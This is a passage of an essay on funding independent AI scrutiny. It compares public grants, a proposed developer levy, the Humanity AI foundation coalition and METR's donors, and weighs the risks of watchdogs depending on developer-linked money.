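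Bak-Coleman and colleagues want governments to fund more independent research. They report that Meta spent $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024, while federal grants for studying misinformation totaled $267 million over the four years of the Biden administration. Meta therefore spent about 650 times as much per year, though most of its money presumably went on building products. Researchers with public grants don't depend on companies to renew their funding, but they are exposed to politics, and the American government has since cut back or ended some research on social media. Public funders may also reward researchers whom company money has already made prominent.

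A levy would legally require developers to pay for independent scrutiny. A company could not time the payment to suit a lawsuit, withdraw it after criticism or claim credit for generosity. It could still lobby over the rate and who distributes the money, so a levy would reduce the risk of opposition capture but give companies more reason to attempt regulatory capture. Fixing the rate in law and giving the distributing body its own board would help limit both kinds of lobbying.

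### The Humanity AI coalition

Private foundations can provide money sooner than a new tax can. The ten foundations behind the $500 million Humanity AI programme want to reduce AI developers' influence over the technology, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025). They coordinate their own grants and contribute to a pooled fund, which Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes an early set of awards, and in September Humanity AI (2026) invited applications for another $10 million.

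On paper, Humanity AI's September *Open Call for Proposals* does well on several of the eight questions. It offers $75,000 to $1 million for up to three years, paid at the start where feasible. Critics are eligible, since one category is for communities that want to push back against AI systems, such as workers challenging surveillance. The call excludes projects that mainly teach people to use AI tools, which was one of the main purposes of OpenAI's first community grants. For projects that rely on AI models, it gives priority to models that anyone can download, so recipients are less likely to depend on one supplier.

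Developers don't choose who gets this money, but the foundations have preferences of their own. A charity enthusiastic about AI tutors may find Humanity AI's application as awkward to write as a sceptic would find OpenAI's. The September call also excludes work that is mainly research. An evaluator that gives up developers' money could apply only if its tests served a particular community. The coalition therefore replaces developers' funding much better for some critics than for others.

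Some of the foundations also have financial ties to developers. Omidyar Network (2024) announced that it had bought Anthropic shares alongside the Ford Foundation when the bankrupt exchange FTX sold its stake. ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat* puts Ford's commitment at $5 million and Omidyar's at $1.5 million. Omidyar hoped that investors who shared Anthropic's stated mission would help protect its commitment to safety. If the two foundations still own the shares, their grants are developer-linked money, like Coefficient's. The original sums were tiny for foundations of this size, but Anthropic's value has multiplied since, and grantees should be able to find out whether the foundations have sold.

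### The cost of refusing

Critics whose work is expensive lose the most by turning down developers' money. Barnes writes that METR has to hire people who could otherwise work for the developers, and that fundraising limits its recruitment. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* describes nonprofit AI laboratories as caught between increasingly wary foundations and the temptation to become businesses. If outside evaluators can't pay specialists, the developers' own staff will do more of the testing. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence objected at a workshop that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

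METR has built a staff of dozens and investigated OpenAI with money from foundations, individual donors and a British public body. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative based at the conference organisation TED. But METR is unusually well known, and a new watchdog with four staff would probably have far fewer donors to approach.

When strict evaluators refuse funding, it may go to lenient ones instead. If three strict evaluators turn down $30 million and two lenient ones accept it, those two can hire the staff and run most of the tests. The strict evaluators keep their independence, but the public may get worse evaluations overall. Regulators and insurers could change this by recognising only reports from evaluators that meet a standard of independence, which would bring those evaluators more work. METR staff have contributed to one such standard, AEF-1,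 according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

The objection that refusing developers' money only moves a group's dependence to other donors is partly true. OpenGlobalRights' *Unpacking funder influence over digital rights nonprofits* describes a 2023 workshop where 30 people from nonprofits, funders and universities discussed how much freedom digital rights groups have as grantees. Some had seen funders reframe projects or insist on programmes outside a group's mission, and changes of government had brought requests to alter agendas. Nonprofits could also feel pressure to follow a funder's new priorities without the funder realising.

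However, these kinds of dependence can threaten different kinds of criticism. A foundation with no AI investments may push a watchdog towards work on schools or workers' rights, but it loses nothing if the watchdog embarrasses OpenAI. For a group that scrutinises developers, replacing a developer's money with that foundation's is usually an improvement, even if the foundation meddles more. A community orchestra gains much less from the switch because it would rarely criticise developers anyway.

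Some watchdogs might compromise by refusing money only from the companies they investigate, but this is difficult because the companies invest in each other. By 2024 Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic and Google had invested at least $2.5 billion, so a watchdog that depends on Google's grants would still have a reason to soften its criticism of Anthropic. A watchdog that needs such grants would be safer taking the money in a single payment and publishing the agreement before its next report on either company.
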